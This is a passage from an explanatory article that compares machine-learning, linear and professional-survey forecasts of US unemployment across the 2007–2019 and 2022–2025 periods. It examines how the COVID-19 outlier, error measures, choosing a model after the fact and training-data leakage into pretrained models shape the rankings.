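| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

In the first period, LGB+ was clearly the most accurate model one and two quarters ahead. But most of its advantage one quarter ahead came from its linear part. Past unemployment was by far the most important predictor, and benefit claims also entered the model linearly. Trees helped capture the effect of past unemployment, which is consistent with unemployment behaving differently when it rises than when it falls. So the best machine-learning result here came largely from choosing and combining linear terms better.

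Goulet Coulombe also rewrites forecasts as weighted averages of past outcomes to show which quarters they rely on. For the second quarter of 2009, a variant that alternates trees and regressions on a fixed schedule predicted a rise of 0.98 points, and the actual rise was 1.03. The four quarters up to early 2009 had the most weight, followed by the four starting in late 1974. The forecast was excellent, but unemployment was already rising steeply, so the model did not have to predict a turning point.

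The models did much worse after the pandemic. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates rapidly in 2022, and series that had signaled earlier recessions pointed to another. Before the pandemic, the most important predictor for forecasts two quarters ahead had been a survey of banks' willingness to lend. Tree-only boosting forecast a large jump in unemployment that never came, and LGB+ made the same mistake on a smaller scale. The term spread and later the Sahm rule also gave false recession signals.

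To find out which series caused the problem, Goulet Coulombe randomly shuffled each one's values and recalculated the errors. Shuffling a useful series should make forecasts worse. For unemployment two quarters ahead, shuffling many of the series made the forecasts better.

The warnings were partly right. Housing starts did slow when interest rates rose, and the alternating variant forecast them well, with an RMSE 17 percent below the autoregression's one quarter ahead. The warnings seem to have failed where they relied on the usual link between tighter credit and job losses. Data from 1961 to 2019 cover more than 230 quarters but only seven recessions, so a model fitted to them has little basis for distinguishing a rise in interest rates that leads to mass layoffs from one that does not.

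The professional forecasters in the SPF did better. Goulet Coulombe finds that, of the methods compared, only the SPF did not forecast a recession in this period. The survey's year-ahead RMSE for unemployment was about half the autoregression's. Panellists could take account of unusual conditions after the pandemic, such as the shortage of workers, but a model fitted to earlier decades could not. However, ridge regression was nearly as accurate a year ahead, so human judgement was not essential.

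The ratios for 2022–2025 are limited evidence because they cover only 13 quarters. The autoregression also forecast badly, so the SPF's ratio of 0.49 does not mean that its forecasts were very accurate. One quarter ahead, neither the advantage of LGB+ before the pandemic nor its disadvantage afterwards is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The comparison for unemployment leaves out 2020 and 2021 because the extreme figures would have distorted it, so it cannot show how well any of these methods would have forecast the largest jump on record.

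### Models chosen in 2010 and tested to 2025

Gogas kept the pandemic in the data, which covered the monthly US unemployment rate from January 1948 to September 2025. The study used the latest 12 values as predictors. It tuned ten models on data up to early 2010 and chose one for each forecast horizon by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting models to the earlier part of the training data and scoring them on the part that follows. It compared the models on the later years only after making these choices.

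This procedure chose a linear model at every horizon. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points for the test period.

| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.82 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Model chosen before the test | 0.90 | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.47 | 1.61 |

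The chosen models were 9 to 35 percent worse than the no-change forecast. Tree models looked much better at longer horizons, and boosting beat the no-change forecast by 19 percent a year ahead. But when Gogas tested whether the best of ten models would do this well by chance, the p-value was 0.12. If none of the ten were truly better than the no-change forecast, a lead this large would still turn up about 12 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual 5 percent standard.

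The test is unusually harsh in one respect, because it never re-estimates the models after early 2010. A real forecaster would have updated them, but updating could have made the forecasts worse, since a few months of data from 2020 can badly distort the coefficients of an ordinary regression.

### How a few months decide the ranking

April 2020 dominates Gogas's results. An RMSE of 0.824 over 185 months means that the squared errors of the no-change forecast add up to

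185 × 0.824² ≈ 126

In April 2020, the unemployment rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on current figures, and 10.4² is 108. That one month out of 185 accounts for 86 percent of the total squared error. Without it, the RMSE would be about 0.31.

None of the models could have predicted the April 2020 jump from past unemployment, so their one-month-ahead errors for that month were all similar. The ranking therefore depended heavily on their forecasts for the months that followed. The chosen model's squared errors add up to about 150. If it had matched the no-change forecast in every other month, a single forecast for May 2020 that was about 5 points too high would account for the whole difference between the two. A linear model that extended April's rise could easily have made such an error.

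The tree models' lead in year-ahead forecasts may have a similarly narrow basis. In April 2020, the no-change forecast for April 2021 was 14.8 percent, and the actual rate was 6.1 percent. A tree fitted to unemployment levels up to early 2010 could not forecast more than 10.8 percent, so it would have been at most 4.7 points too high, compared with 8.7 for no change. This limit happened to help because unemployment fell back within the year. If the 2020 jump had been permanent, the same limit would have made the trees' forecasts too low.

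By a rough calculation, 18 of the 182 year-ahead forecasts account for more than four fifths of the no-change forecast's squared error. Nine were made in April to December 2019 for the same months of 2020, and the other nine were made in those months of 2020 for 2021. Although the test covers about 15 years, it mostly measures how well forecasts did around the COVID-19 shock.

Leaving out the extreme months has an equally large effect. Suppose an autoregression has a typical error of 0.3 points one quarter ahead over 51 quarters, and LGB+ has 0.67 times that error. Now add the second quarter of 2020, when unemployment rose by 9.2 points, and assume both models predicted no change.

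| Quarters included | Autoregression, sum of squared errors | LGB+, sum of squared errors | Ratio of RMSEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 ordinary quarters | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Plus 2020 Q2 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 0.99 |

The model's 33 percent advantage shrinks to 1 percent, even though its forecasts in the other 51 quarters are the same. Goulet Coulombe's omission of 2020 is therefore defensible for comparing models in ordinary recessions. It would mislead only readers who took the result as evidence about a shock like COVID-19.

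The choice of error measure affects which forecast ranks higher even when the pandemic is excluded. In Goulet Coulombe's test for 2007–2019, the SPF's RMSE one quarter ahead was 7 percent higher than the autoregression's, but its average miss was 5 percent lower. The survey was usually closer but occasionally much further off. A finance ministry that would run out of money for benefits after one very large miss should care about RMSE, while a firm making many small hiring decisions may prefer the forecast that is usually closer.

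### Choosing a model after seeing the results

Of ten models run over 2010–2025, boosting did best, beating the no-change forecast by 19 percent a year ahead. Reporting only that result would be misleading, because a forecaster using Gogas's procedure in 2010 would have picked the linear model and done 16 percent worse than no change.

To measure how often this kind of selection misleads, Gogas simulated series of 300 months and tested ten models on the last 60. In some simulations the series was a random walk, so a model could beat a no-change forecast only by chance. In others, the predictors contained a weak or strong signal about the next change. The table shows how often a model counted as beating the no-change forecast under each rule.

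| Rule for declaring success | No signal (%) | Weak signal (%) | Strong signal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of ten models in the test period beats no change | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen before the test beats no change | 21–25 | 41 | 81 |
| Model chosen before the test beats no change by a statistically significant margin | 0–1 | 5 | 36 |

Picking the best-performing model afterwards produced a false success in about a third of cases. Choosing the model in advance reduced false successes a little, and requiring a significant difference removed nearly all of them.

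Another common mistake is to judge a forecast by how closely it follows the actual series on a chart. In simulations where no model could beat a forecast of no change, the chosen model still accounted for at least half the variation in the test period over 90 percent of the time, because any forecast that stays close to last month's rate will do so.

The strict rule missed a strong signal in nearly two thirds of cases, so the tree models' lead for US unemployment could be real even though it is not significant. Gogas calls this a reasonable hypothesis to test with new data.

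Goulet Coulombe's study, which uses quarterly data and many more predictors, is a partial test of whether tree models have a lasting advantage at long horizons. In forecasts one year ahead, random forests beat the autoregression by 10 percent and tree-only boosting beat it by 15 percent in 2007–2019, but both were about 45 percent worse than it in 2022–2025. These results only weakly support a lasting advantage.

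### Models that may already have seen the outcome

A pretrained model learns general patterns from a large collection of data before it is applied to a particular forecasting problem. TabPFN, the one in Goulet Coulombe's test, takes past predictors and outcomes as input and produces a forecast in one pass, without the usual fitting. Its year-ahead unemployment forecasts had the lowest error of any method in 2007–2019. In 2022–2025, it was the only method in the table above that beat the autoregression one quarter ahead, but its forecasts two and four quarters ahead were worse than the autoregression's.

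TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial tables, so it did not learn the actual path of US unemployment. A model pretrained on real economic series or internet text might have. If its training data include the unemployment rate for April 2020, or news articles about it, then forecasting that month from data up to March is partly a test of memory. Leaving the later figures out of the input does not solve this problem, for 2020 or for 2008, because the model's coefficients may already contain the information.

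A strong result over either recession would therefore need evidence about what was in the training data. The safest alternative is to test such a model only on months after its training data end, using forecasts recorded before the figures came out. For a model whose training data run past 2020, no fair test on a severe US turning point is possible yet, because US unemployment has not risen sharply since then. The rise that began in 2023 was too slow to show how well a model would forecast a jump of several percentage points.
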